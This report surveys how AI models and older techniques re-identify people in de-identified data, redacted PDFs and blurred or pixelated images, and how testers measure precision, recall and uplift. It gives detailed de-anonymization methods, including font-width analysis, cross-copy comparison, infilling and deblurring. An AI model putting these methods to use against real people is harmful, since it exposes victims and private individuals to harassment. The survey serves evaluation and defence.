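# Testing AI systems for their ability to identify people in anonymized or redacted material

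## How identities are hidden and why hiding can fail

De-identification means removing or altering details in a record, document or image so that it no longer identifies a particular person. Hospitals do this before they share patient files with researchers, courts do it before they publish documents, and newspapers do it when they blur a witness's face. People who post online under an invented name protect themselves in a similar way. Re-identification, also called de-anonymization, means linking the protected material back to the person.

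Anonymization and redaction never protected identities perfectly. They worked largely because undoing them took skill and time, and AI models can now do that work at little cost. This raises the questions of which protections AI weakens, by how much, and how testers can measure this.

### Identifiers, pseudonyms and anonymity

A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or passport number, identifies a person on its own. A quasi-identifier, such as a birth date, postcode or job, does not identify anyone alone but narrows the possibilities when combined with others. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls removing the direct identifiers "trivial and insufficient". Under US health law, for example, a hospital may release patient records after removing 18 listed categories of detail, but only if it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify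 someone. A rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease fails that condition even after removing all 18 categories.

A person can be identified without being named. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, put its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* out for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. In the board's example, a street camera shows many people wearing black suits and many walking dogs, but only one person doing both.

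Pseudonymous data replaces a person's name with a stand-in, such as a patient number or a username, while the information linking the two is held elsewhere. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the holder to keep that information separately and under safeguards (quoted in Korff, *DPO Handbook*). Because the link can be restored, such data still counts as personal, as the EDPB (2025) confirmed in its guidance on pseudonyms. Data is anonymous only if the chance of identifying anyone in it is insignificant, though the chance need not be zero. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. A hospital that sends extracts from its files to a research institute can still recognise its patients in them, but the institute may not be able to.

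### A table of eight people

Suppose a clinic deletes the names from eight patient records and publishes the rest.

| Record | Birth year | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1984 | woman | 4101 | asthma |
| 2 | 1984 | woman | 4101 | migraine |
| 3 | 1984 | woman | 4101 | anaemia |
| 4 | 1991 | man | 4101 | diabetes |
| 5 | 1991 | man | 4101 | diabetes |
| 6 | 1991 | woman | 4102 | asthma |
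| 7 | 1991 | woman | 4102 | eczema |
| 8 | 1991 | woman | 4101 | epilepsy |

A man knows that a colleague went to this clinic, and that she is a woman born in 1991 who lives in postcode 4101. Five of the eight records have her birth year, and three of those belong to women. Only record 8 also has her postcode, so he learns that she has epilepsy. Any two of these details would have left at least three candidates. What he already knew is called auxiliary information, which is anything an attacker knows or can look up besides the protected material. The same thing happens on a national scale. Latanya Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) cites an estimate that postcode, gender and full birth date likely make 87% of Americans unique.

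Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times. The clinic's table has k = 1, because record 8's combination is unique. If the clinic shortens the postcodes to 410*, record 8 joins records 6 and 7 in a group of three. The other groups are the two men and the three older women, so the table now has k = 2, the size of its smallest group. Anyone who matches the table against a voter list or a staff directory on these three details will find at least two records for each person.

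The guarantee does not always keep a person's diagnosis private. Records 4 and 5 both list diabetes, so anyone who knows that a certain man born in 1991 is in the table learns that he has diabetes, even without knowing which row is his. Two of the groups in Sweeney's eleven-row example have the same weakness.

A second release can also undo the protection. Suppose the clinic later publishes the same records with full postcodes but no column for sex. That table also has k = 2, but epilepsy occurs only once in each table, so a reader can join the two rows and learn that the patient is a woman in postcode 4101 who was born in 1991. Sweeney described this attack too, and advised data holders to assume that anything they have already released can be used for matching.

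The harder problem is that the method assumes the data holder can tell which columns an attacker could match with outside sources. Sweeney stated this assumption and conceded that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. The assumption is at least workable for a table with a handful of columns. But an interview transcript or ten years of forum posts has no columns, and any remark in it, such as a mention of a sick dog or a conference in a small town, may be a quasi-identifier.

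### Three ways protection fails

Sometimes the hidden content is still in the file. If someone redacts a PDF by drawing a black rectangle over a line, the text stays underneath, where anyone can select and copy it. Readers recovered passages from some of the Epstein files this way. Similarly, a photograph may carry the coordinates of where it was taken. Exploiting these mistakes takes almost no skill, but someone has to check for them. A model can check faster than a person, so it can go through a whole archive where a reporter would try a few documents.

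In other cases the content is gone, but what remains rules out most possibilities. Pixelation replaces blocks of an image with their average colour, and only some faces or words would produce those averages. Even when the publisher has deleted the text under a black bar, the bar's width limits what the text could have been. If 500 people might be the one named in a document, and only 12 of their names fit the bar, the redaction has mostly failed. A model can then improve the guesses, because it has learned which names, phrases and faces are likely and can rank the 12 names using the sentences around the bar. But the top name is only the most likely one unless the surrounding text or an outside source excludes the other 11. Similarly, when a model turns a blur into a sharp face, the result may show someone who does not exist.

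The clinic's table contains none of the hidden content, but an attacker can still identify people by matching the surrounding facts to outside information. An agent, which is a language model that plans and uses tools such as web search over many steps, can do this work by listing the clues in a text, searching for people who fit them and ruling out those who do not. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report paying between $1 and $4 per online profile for work that they estimate could take a human investigator hours. In their account, the models relied on the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, and what is new is the low cost.

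A model can also identify someone from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. This is called parametric recall, and Wen and Li (2026) measured it separately from search in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the direct identifiers and asked models who was speaking. Without web search, three models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees, and they did better with it. When they masked names in the text, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample of the interviews that models could identify before the masking. All the interviewees had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, so they were easier to identify than most people.

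A text can reveal who wrote it even if it contains no identifying facts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that models without web access can often name the author of a single text. The models' accuracy depends partly on how much of the author's writing was in their training data.

### Practical obscurity and the mosaic effect

Practical obscurity is the privacy people have when accessible information about them is hard to find and connect. The phrase gained legal standing from the 1989 US Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. A CBS reporter and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the parts of Charles Medico's criminal record that were public record. His family's firm had alleged ties to organised crime. The Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's view that a person has little privacy left in such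 facts. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

The opinion also recognised that a compilation can affect privacy more than its separate pieces do. This idea, which courts call the mosaic theory or mosaic effect, comes from intelligence work. Just Security quotes the legal scholar David Pozen as saying that items of little or no use to their possessor can become significant when combined. US agencies have long invoked the theory to withhold documents. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *This week in transparency* describes this practice as based on a realistic fear but often abused. The article also quotes a White House definition that applies the idea to personal data, under which a dataset that poses no risk of identifying anyone on its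 own may pose one once someone cross-references it with other available information.

European law also considers how much effort identification takes. The EDPB disregards methods that would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour, but it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of running known attacks. It also thinks AI may shorten the work of gathering public information from scattered sources. An anonymous dataset can therefore become personal data again without being altered, once the chance of identification is no longer insignificant. Whoever processes it is then accountable for it.

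Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for pseudonymous users online, but their experiments support a weaker claim. Researchers need to know the right answers to score an attack, so most of the tests used one of two methods. They either took accounts that people had openly linked to their real names and removed the link, or split one person's posting history in two and had the models match the halves. They acknowledge that people who never hid are probably easier to find than people who tried to hide.

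### Precision, recall and uplift

Precision is the share of an attacker's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 pseudonymous accounts and 10,000 named profiles to search for matches, called the candidate pool. The owners of 600 of the accounts are in the pool, so the base rate is 60%. The model names an owner for 200 accounts, gets 180 right, and declines to answer on the rest. Its precision is 180/200, or 90%, and its recall is 180/600, or 30%.

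If the model had guessed on every account, it would probably have identified more of the owners, but it would also have wrongly named many other people, who might then be harassed for posts they didn't write. Researchers therefore usually compare recall at a fixed precision.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of accounts whose owners are in the candidate pool. Unlike a real attacker, a tester can choose this share. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 accounts, 600 of which have owners in the pool. It correctly identifies 180 of those 600 and wrongly names someone for 20 of the other 400, so its precision is 90%. If only 60 of the 1,000 accounts had owners in the pool, the same rates would give 18 correct identifications and 47 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 28%.

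Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can identify people with the AI system than with the best alternative. If an older program at 90% precision finds 18 of the original 600 owners, its recall is 3%, a tenth of the model's. Lermen and colleagues found a far larger gap in a real experiment. At 99% precision, their method linked 45.1% of accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the classical technique.

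The uplift depends on what the model is compared with. A patient human investigator might find everyone the model finds, and then the only uplift would be lower cost. At three hours an account, that investigator would need about a year and a half of full-time work for 1,000 accounts, while an agent at $1 to $4 a profile would cost at most $4,000.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. Developers or outside testers run these evaluations to inform decisions about release and safeguards. To evaluate attacks on privacy, testers need protected material whose subjects they know, and a measurement of what an attacker could do without the model. Without that baseline, the raw score can be badly misleading. For example, a model that recovers every name from a carelessly redacted PDF provides almost no uplift, because copying and pasting the text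 would reveal the same names. Naming even a tenth of the speakers in carefully redacted interviews may provide a great deal of uplift.

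## Redacted documents

### Text left under a black box

Drawing a black rectangle over text in a PDF does not remove the text, because the file stores text and shapes separately. A proper redaction tool deletes the text before drawing the rectangle, but the result looks the same on screen.

The best-known recent case concerns Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The Epstein Files Transparency Act required the US Justice Department to publish its records on him by December 19, 2025. The department released a first batch that day, and readers soon reported that they could copy text from under the black boxes. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* says its reporters did the same. One affected document was a government exhibit from the US Virgin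 Islands' lawsuit against the executors of Epstein's estate.

The new release was probably not the source of the recoverable text, though many people blamed it. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a random sample of the batch's 4,085 PDFs for the PDF Association, an industry body. The department had turned the pages into images and blacked out the pixels, so there was nothing left to copy. The recoverable text that Wyatt traced came from court exhibits the department had released earlier, and anyone could have read it by copying it before the December release. Wyatt did not analyse the 10,593 further PDFs that the department published later that month.

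Finding text left under redaction boxes does not require AI, even in bulk. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) built Edact-Ray, a program that looks for filled boxes and checks for letters underneath. They ran it on RECAP, a public archive of more than 10 million US federal court documents, and found 6,541 names still under their boxes. A language model would mainly help a user who could not otherwise write or run such a program.

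The worst harm to Epstein's victims came from names that reviewers had not redacted. On January 30, 2026, the department published about three million more pages. According to the Associated Press's *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in*, they included nude photographs, abuse victims' names and faces, and full bank account and Social Security numbers. That weekend, two lawyers wrote to a federal judge in New York. They described thousands of failures to redact identifying information and said the lives of nearly 100 victims had been "turned upside down". One woman said she had received death threats after 51 entries included her private banking information.

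The next day the Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents and media files, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files*. The department blamed "technical or human error" and said it hoped to repost corrected versions of flagged documents within 24 to 36 hours.

Officials gave very different error rates. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put the errors at 0.001% of the material, which would be about 35 of the 3.5 million pages he said the department had released. A department spokesperson told Fowler and Diaz that 0.1% of pages, or more than 3,000, had exposed victims (*Powerful people, random redactions*, 2026). The number of documents withdrawn fits the second figure much better. The dispute continued into November, when the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration for botching the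 release, according to the Associated Press's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

### Spacing that reveals deleted text

Even when a tool deletes the text, it usually leaves a gap of the same width. Letters in most fonts differ in width, so the gap rules out most names. In Times New Roman, for example, the letters i, j, l and t are all 569 units wide, a, c, e and z are 909, and m is 1,593. Bland and colleagues group letters and words of equal width into classes. Adding up the widths they list gives these totals for four surnames:

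| Surname | Letter widths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lam | 1,251 + 909 + 1,593 | 3,753 |
| Rice | 1,366 + 569 + 909 + 909 | 3,753 |
| Kim | 1,479 + 569 + 1,593 | 3,641 |
| Cole | 1,366 + 1,024 + 569 + 909 | 3,868 |

A gap of 3,753 units could hide Lam or Rice, even though Rice has one more letter, but not Kim or Cole.

PDFs made with Microsoft Word can reveal more than the width of a redacted name. Word lays out text using letter widths that differ slightly from those in the font. These differences add up along each line, and when Word saves a PDF, it corrects for them by shifting some letters, often by far too little for a reader to see. The shifts after a name depend partly on the letters in the name. If someone redacts the name after making the PDF, the shifts in the rest of the line can survive, and they may distinguish two names of equal width.

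Edact-Ray takes a list of candidate names for a redaction, works out the spacing that each would have produced, and discards those that do not match the spacing in the file. It cannot find a name that is missing from the list.

Bland and colleagues also tested 11 redaction tools found through ordinary web searches, and none concealed the width of the redacted text. Two left the full text in the file by default. Four deleted the text but kept both its exact width and the small shifts, and two kept the width without the shifts. The other three, including Adobe's in its usual mode, turned the page into an image, which still shows the approximate width. Adobe disputes that its tool works this way.

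The study measures these leaks in bits. If all candidates are equally likely, each bit halves the number that remain. A typical Word PDF leaks about 13 bits about a redacted surname, which divides the number of candidates by 2¹³, or 8,192. That is enough to identify one name in a list of about 8,000, such as the employees of a large company. If the candidates are instead the 3.9 million possible combinations of a first initial and an American surname, the same leak leaves nearly 500.

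The researchers estimated an attacker's chances of recovering a redacted name by placing names in text from New York Times articles, typesetting it in several fonts and redacting the names. They took full names from the voter rolls of three US states, where a name carries 19.6 bits of uncertainty. In the worst case, a Word PDF in Calibri, the redacted page leaked 15.9 of those bits. The simulated attacker guessed correctly 38% of the time, more than the 8% suggested by the remaining 3.7 bits, which correspond to about 13 equally likely names.

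The rate is higher because the remaining uncertainty is uneven. Suppose a third of the gaps fit exactly one name, and the rest each fit 48 equally likely names. The average uncertainty would still be 3.7 bits, but a guesser would be right about 35% of the time. Some names are also much more common than others, and the simulated attacker always chose the most common one that fit.

Surnames alone were easier to guess. They carry 13.1 bits of uncertainty when drawn according to how common they are.

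| How the PDF was made | Bits leaked about a surname | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no small shifts | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

In a typewriter-style font such as Courier, every letter has the same width, so the width of a redaction reveals only the number of hidden letters. Wyatt noticed that some of the correctly redacted Epstein files use Courier and that readers can count the hidden letters by comparing neighbouring lines. By Bland and colleagues' measure, the letter count leaks 2.7 bits about a surname, which would still cut a list of equally likely candidates to about 15% of its length.

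The method worked much less well on real documents. The researchers searched released government records for redactions they could attack in Word PDFs, and found 778. No dictionary entry fit the gap in 422 of these. At least one entry fit each of the other 356, which are probably the "over 300" vulnerable redactions in the study's summary. Only eight had exactly one match, and five of those came from a group of nine redactions that hid countries, nationalities and an acronym, so the list of possibilities was short. In the largest collection, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, the median redaction fit 494 names from a dictionary of about seven million.

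Choosing the most common match could also give the wrong answer. The researchers tested the method on two redacted names that they could read because the text was still under the box. The first gap fit 24 names, and the correct one was the 14th most common. The second fit 210, and the correct one ranked 127th. The researchers therefore describe the method as a way to rule names out.

This attack needs no AI either. Edact-Ray is an ordinary program that can test about 80,000 guesses a second on an old laptop. The hard part was working out how Word shifts letters, which took expertise and several months. The researchers have not released those rules, but this protects people only while the work remains difficult to repeat. A capable coding model might shorten it, though the researchers did not test this. The attack also needs a good list of candidates. The researchers chose their lists by hand,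 but noted that machine learning could automate the choice.

### Different redactions on copies of the same page

A large release often contains the same page several times, for instance as an email, as part of a later reply and as a court exhibit. If different reviewers redact the copies, a name stays hidden only if all of them catch it. If six reviewers each check one copy, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing the name, the chance that at least one copy shows it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or nearly 6%.

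In the Epstein release, Fowler and Diaz found six copies of one Justice Department presentation about the case, each with different information blocked out. The department's protocol told its 500 reviewers to mark duplicates, including emails already contained in a longer chain, but many duplicates were released anyway. Rye (2026) quotes the instruction in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*.

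People can compare two copies of a document without AI, but finding the copies among three million pages is much harder. For that, the New York Times had help from a system it had built for a different purpose. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned reporters' questions into database searches of the files, the newspaper's archive and other outlets' headlines, then returned a report with citations. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 published stories drew on its reports.

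The team also built a tool called Diff to separate new material from old by matching pages that look or read alike. Diff represents each page by two sets of numbers. An AI model produces one set from the meaning of the text, and a simple program produces the other from the pattern of light and dark on the page. Diff can therefore match two scans even if one is slightly tilted or its text is garbled. The score for a pair of pages is (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3, and Diff flags any pair that scores at least 0.92.

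Diff compared each of about 2.7 million pages with its closest match and flagged about 630,000 of them. The team checked a sample of 400 pairs by hand and estimated that only 28% of the flagged pairs were true duplicates, but that Diff caught 86% of the true duplicates among the closest matches. Some of the apparent errors were valuable because they showed the same page with different redactions, "uncovering names and details" hidden in one version. These pairs were also the easiest to miss because the differences pushed their scores close to the cutoff.

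Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many names Diff exposed this way. They had not instructed the agent to recover redacted text, and it told reporters so when they asked. The result shows that a system can undo redactions without being asked, by grouping similar pages. The benefit from AI is mainly speed, but its size is unknown because the team did not test the visual comparison alone, an older technique that might have found many of the same pairs.

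Reporters also used the agent to look for the author of an anonymous document. The agent compared the document's writing style with other material in the files and found a different document with similar writing, in which the person's name was not redacted. The paper does not report whether the identification was correct.

### Guessing from context

Many language models learn in training to guess a missing word from the words around it. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) used one such model, BART, to fill gaps in redacted sentences. In one example, its guess was grammatical and plausible but wrong. As the researchers hid more words, BART's guesses became worse and simulated attacks became less effective. Hiding more context therefore protects privacy better, but it also makes a document less useful. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) found that more advanced models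 can remove more of the sensitive information but still have difficulty preserving the rest.

The first large test on court rulings found little risk of re-identification. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk*, gave language models 7,673 anonymized rulings from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and asked them to name the people involved. The court, which knew the answers, checked the plausible guesses. Two small models trained on legal text each identified one person, the same in both cases, and no other model identified anyone. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, tried only 50 of the rulings. It kept answering that the person was not named in the text, which the researchers thought might reflect its privacy training.

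One success in 7,673 is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of these people were identifiable at all. If public sources could have revealed only ten of them, the models identified a tenth of those they could have. The researchers therefore built a second test from seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand, using newspaper articles. Without the articles, the models identified nobody. When a search step picked out relevant passages from the articles for the models to read, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, although each gave the full name only once. Both models missed the two cases that the humans had found easiest.

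The same models did much better on famous people. The team took 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, removed the subjects' names and let each model make five guesses. In 71% of cases, at least one of GPT-4's guesses matched part of the right name. This measure is generous, since "Max Orwell" would count as a match for "George Orwell". But the contrast with the rulings suggests that the models' main problem was a lack of information about ordinary people. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions also did better.

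Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how re-identification depends on the background documents available. They used 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked names, dates, places and other details by hand. Their system searched a collection of background documents for relevant passages, and a language model then filled in the masked details one at a time. With no background documents, neither of the two models tested recovered any direct identifier exactly. With legal summaries, reports and artificial news articles about the cases, the better of the two recovered about 6% of the direct identifiers. When the collection also contained the unredacted rulings, the other model recovered 29%.

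Filling in details did not always reveal the person. In a separate step, a program ranked the 127 possible people for each ruling. With every detail still masked, the right person was in the top ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Filling in the blanks using the background documents raised this only to 33%, but it reached as much as 61% when the collection included the original rulings.

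A newer model improved the results mainly when the answer was in the collection. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), Charpentier and Lison compared two versions of the same small model, one of which reasons at length before answering. With general background documents, both versions recovered between 5% and 8% of direct identifiers. With the original rulings available, the reasoning version recovered up to 82% and the other up to 77%. The reasoning version took 25 times as long on average.

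Giving the attacker the original document can be realistic, because when a release is redacted inconsistently, the original or something close to it may be elsewhere in the same archive. A model that can barely guess a name from one page may then only need to find another copy where the name is visible.

All of these tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. Current agents can also search for background information themselves. Web search partly explains why Wen and Li found much higher success rates even after masking names, though their subjects had public pages about themselves. Even a much better model may be unable to identify a defendant who appears in no news story or public profile.

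### Combining context with spacing

Language models may matter most when combined with the spacing attack. A model can suggest people who fit the story, and a program can then check which of their names fit the gap. In a 2024 comment on the security blog Schneier on Security, Bland wrote that his team had tried using a language model for automated web search, and that in a number of cases this was enough to find the true name and confirm the result of the spacing method.

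Another commenter doubted that the model was useful. If the context gives few clues, too many names will fit, and if it points to a particular department, an ordinary program can test the names of everyone who works there.

The objection is right if the attacker already has a staff list. Suppose a document shows that the hidden person worked in an office of 200 people, and the gap fits about one name in 14,000, as it did for the median redaction in the Freedom of Information Act documents. The expected number of other employees whose names would fit by chance is 199/14,000, or about 0.014. If exactly one name on the list fits, it is almost certainly the right one. Chance matches would be somewhat more common in practice because many names have similar widths, but the attacker still wouldn't need AI.

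Often there is no ready list of candidates for a redacted name. The context may show only that the person attended certain meetings or worked on a project some years ago. Someone would have to assemble the candidates from old web pages, press releases and reports, which may be too much work for a single redaction. An AI agent could do this easily. A redaction that leaves hundreds of possible names when checked against a national dictionary might leave only one when checked against the agent's list.

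The combination can also produce convincing mistakes. Bland warned that the information an attacker gives the model can bias its guesses towards the expected answer. If the model then names the person the attacker already suspects, and the name fits the gap, the two results may seem to confirm the suspicion independently. But the gap that hid "Schuyler" would have fit 209 other names equally well.

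## Blurred and pixelated images

People who publish photographs and screenshots often hide faces and names with a blur or a grid of coloured squares, because a black box looks jarring. These filters leave more behind than a box does. How much they leave depends on the filter:

y = f(x) + noise

Blurring or pixelating an image applies a filter to it, and rounding and file compression add noise. An attacker has the published image and can often work out the filter. The attacker can then recover the original if the noise is small and the filter turns every original into a different published image. If many originals would produce the same published image, nobody can tell from that image alone which one was real.

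An attacker can try to undo the blurring or pixelation, apply the same filter to a photo of every candidate and look for a match, or train a program to recognise people in filtered images directly.

### What swirls, blurs and pixelation do

A swirl rotates pixels around a centre by an angle that depends on their distance from it. This keeps almost all the detail, so rotating the pixels back restores the picture.

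A man who appeared in photographs of child sexual abuse had hidden his face with a digital swirl. German police found several hundred of the pictures during a 2004 investigation, according to *Interpol Working with Broadcast Media, Operations VICO and IDent*, a case study from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Specialists at Germany's federal police reversed the swirl. On October 8, 2007, INTERPOL asked the public to help identify him, its first worldwide appeal of this kind (INTERPOL, 2007). Thai police arrested a suspect on October 19, INTERPOL later reported. The German police would not describe their method, but it was probably not difficult. The Associated Press got an "almost recognizable" face in a few minutes with commercial software, according to its report in The Spokesman-Review.

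A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Take a row of three pixels with brightness 80, 20 and 80, surrounded by black, which counts as 0. Suppose the blur gives each pixel half its own brightness plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The blurred row is then 45, 50, 45. If the attacker calls the unknown originals a, b and c, the blurred row gives three equations:

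a/2 + b/4 = 45
a/4 + b/2 + c/4 = 50
b/4 + c/2 = 45

Their only solution is 80, 20, 80, so the original row can be recovered from the blurred one. Noise makes the recovery less accurate. If compression changed the middle value from 50 to 51, the solution would be 78, 24, 78, so an error of 1 in the blurred image would become an error of 4 in the restored one. Heavier blurs magnify errors further.

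Pixelation would replace all three pixels with their average, 60. The attacker would then have one equation for three unknowns, and 60, 60, 60 or 20, 80, 80 would fit it just as well as the original values. A real picture loses far more information. A 64 × 64-pixel greyscale face has 4,096 brightness values, and pixelating it into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks keeps only 16 averages.

### Undoing a blur

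Common image software rounds its results and takes shortcuts, so an attacker cannot simply solve the equations for the blur. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that avoids this problem by refining a guess at the original image. It starts with random noise, blurs it exactly as the software would, and measures how far the result is from the published image. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the difference, and repeats the process 5,000 times.

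The researchers, who work at Meta, show some restored faces from a research dataset, but they measured success on digits and licence plates to avoid identifying real people. The table shows how many characters on the plates an automatic reader got right.

| Filter | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 35% | 88% |
| Heavier blur | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 grid | 24.6% | 24.6% |

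The plate reader scored 22% even when a single colour replaced the whole plate, perhaps because it had learned the fixed structure of European plates. Pixelation therefore removed almost all the information it could read from a plate.

The attack cannot undo pixelation because pixelating an already pixelated image changes nothing. The published picture is therefore a perfect solution, as are countless other images, so nothing steers the program towards the original.

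These figures describe a worst case, in which the attacker knows the exact software, its settings and the blurred area. This is sometimes realistic because some datasets come with the code that blurred them. Otherwise the attacker has to find these details by experiment. The researchers also had to rewrite each library's blur, including its rounding and its treatment of edges, in a form their program could use. A coding model could probably shorten that work, but they did not test this.

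### Obscuring every candidate and comparing

Pixelation protects much less when there are few possible originals. Suppose someone pixelates a four-digit number in calculator-style digits. An attacker who knows the font, its size and the position of the grid can draw all 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999, pixelate each one and compare it with the published image.

If one block covers the upper half of each digit and another covers the lower half, the shade of each block shows how many bars it contains, with the middle bar counting as half a bar in each.

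| Digit | Bars in upper block | Bars in lower block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 or 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

If the hidden number is 7096, the upper blocks contain 2, 3, 3.5 and 2.5 bars, and the lower blocks contain 1, 3, 2.5 and 3.5. No other number produces these values. To find the number, the attacker subtracts each candidate's block values from the published ones, squares the differences and adds them up. The correct number scores 0, while 7006 scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With compression noise, the correct number would not score exactly 0, so the attacker would choose the candidate with the lowest score, which might sometimes be a wrong number with similar block values.

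Larger blocks leave more possible numbers. With one block per digit, 0, 6 and 9 look identical because each has six bars, and 27 numbers fit the pixelated image. With one block over the whole number, the attacker learns only that it contains 21 bars, which is true of 1,272 numbers.

The same method works on words, but the number of possible strings grows quickly with length. Dheera Venkatraman described the basic attack in a 2007 blog post. Hill, Zhou and colleagues made it practical for whole sentences in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (2016). They generated thousands of pixelated samples and trained a statistical model of which patterns different groups of letters produce and which letters tend to follow one another. For instance, if a block averages two letters together, "qu" and "uq" may look the same, but the model gives "qu" a higher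 probability because it is far more common in English.

The researchers scored the recovered text by how many single-character corrections it needed, so 90% means one correction for every ten characters. They considered anything above 70% easy to understand. When the pixelation blocks were as large as the font size, English sentences scored between 91% and 96% on average across four fonts and seven sizes. Blurring did not protect text much better. On 24-point text, the model scored above 70% up to a blur radius of 45 pixels, while direct comparison did so only up to 15 pixels.

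The statistical model also handled compression better than direct comparison did. In one test, the researchers asked someone else to pixelate an email address in a screenshot, then saved the result as a lower-quality file. The model recovered the address exactly, while direct comparison produced gibberish. They say the model also worked on every real screenshot they examined, but they did not publish those results because the people who posted the screenshots had meant to hide the text.

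The slowest step was often finding how the grid lined up with the text. Accuracy fell quickly if the alignment was off by even a few pixels, so the researchers had to use trial and error. An AI agent could probably do this work, which would make the attack available to people who lack the skill or patience for it. Recovering the text has been possible without modern AI since at least 2016.

### Recognising a face without restoring it

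Lighting, angle and expression vary too much for an attacker to list every possible photograph of a face, but a neural network can learn what a particular person looks like after pixelation. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, filtered photographs of known people, trained a network on some of the filtered images and tested it on the rest.

| People to choose from | Filter | Correct first guesses | Random guessing |
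|---|---|---|---|
| 40 volunteers | None | 95% | 2.5% |
| 40 volunteers | YouTube's face blur | 58% | 2.5% |
| 40 volunteers | Pixelation, 16-pixel blocks | 96% | 2.5% |
| 530 celebrities | None | 75% | 0.2% |
| 530 celebrities | Pixelation, 16-pixel blocks | 58% | 0.2% |

The researchers themselves could not recognise the blurred faces. Pixelation did not really make the volunteers easier to identify. That test used only 80 photographs, so the difference between 95% and 96% is one photograph.

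The conditions favoured the attacker. The network had about 115 training photographs of each celebrity, and everyone in the test was in the candidate pool. The network also had to name a celebrity every time, and would have done so even for a picture of a stranger, so these results provide little evidence of how the method would work on a photograph of an unknown passer-by.

The pixelation was also fairly fine. Blocks of 16 pixels on a face 224 pixels wide leave a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 squares. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested much coarser grids, though only on digits. Both teams trained networks on the same collection of handwritten digits, which allows a comparison across nine years:

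| Grid left after pixelation | Accuracy in 2016 | Accuracy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| 2 × 2 | 52.1% | 51.2% |

McPherson and colleagues expected better networks to be more accurate. The lack of improvement suggests that accuracy is limited by how much information the pixelation leaves, which a stronger model cannot change. Less uniform images were harder to identify. On pixelated photographs of house numbers, the 2025 accuracy was 55% with a 4 × 4 grid and 24%, close to chance, with a 2 × 2 grid. On blurred house numbers, it was 72% to 84%.

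### Restored faces that belong to nobody

Image generators can turn a handful of coloured squares into a sharp portrait. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) distinguishes two processes that can contribute to such a restoration: inversion, which undoes the filter, and reconstruction, which fills in missing details from what faces usually look like. For example, the colour of one eye normally reveals the colour of the other. But features that faces have in common do little to distinguish one person from another.

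A program that reconstructs a face from a pixelated image can produce one very different from the real person's. PULSE, which researchers at Duke University released in 2020, took a low-resolution picture and searched the output of a face generator for a sharp face that would shrink to the same picture. When a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

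PULSE was designed to find a realistic face that matched the pixels, and it did. Many faces matched, including Obama's, and the choice among them depended on which faces the generator tended to produce. Shrinking the restored face and comparing it with the pixelated image would not have revealed the mistake, because PULSE had selected the face to pass that test.

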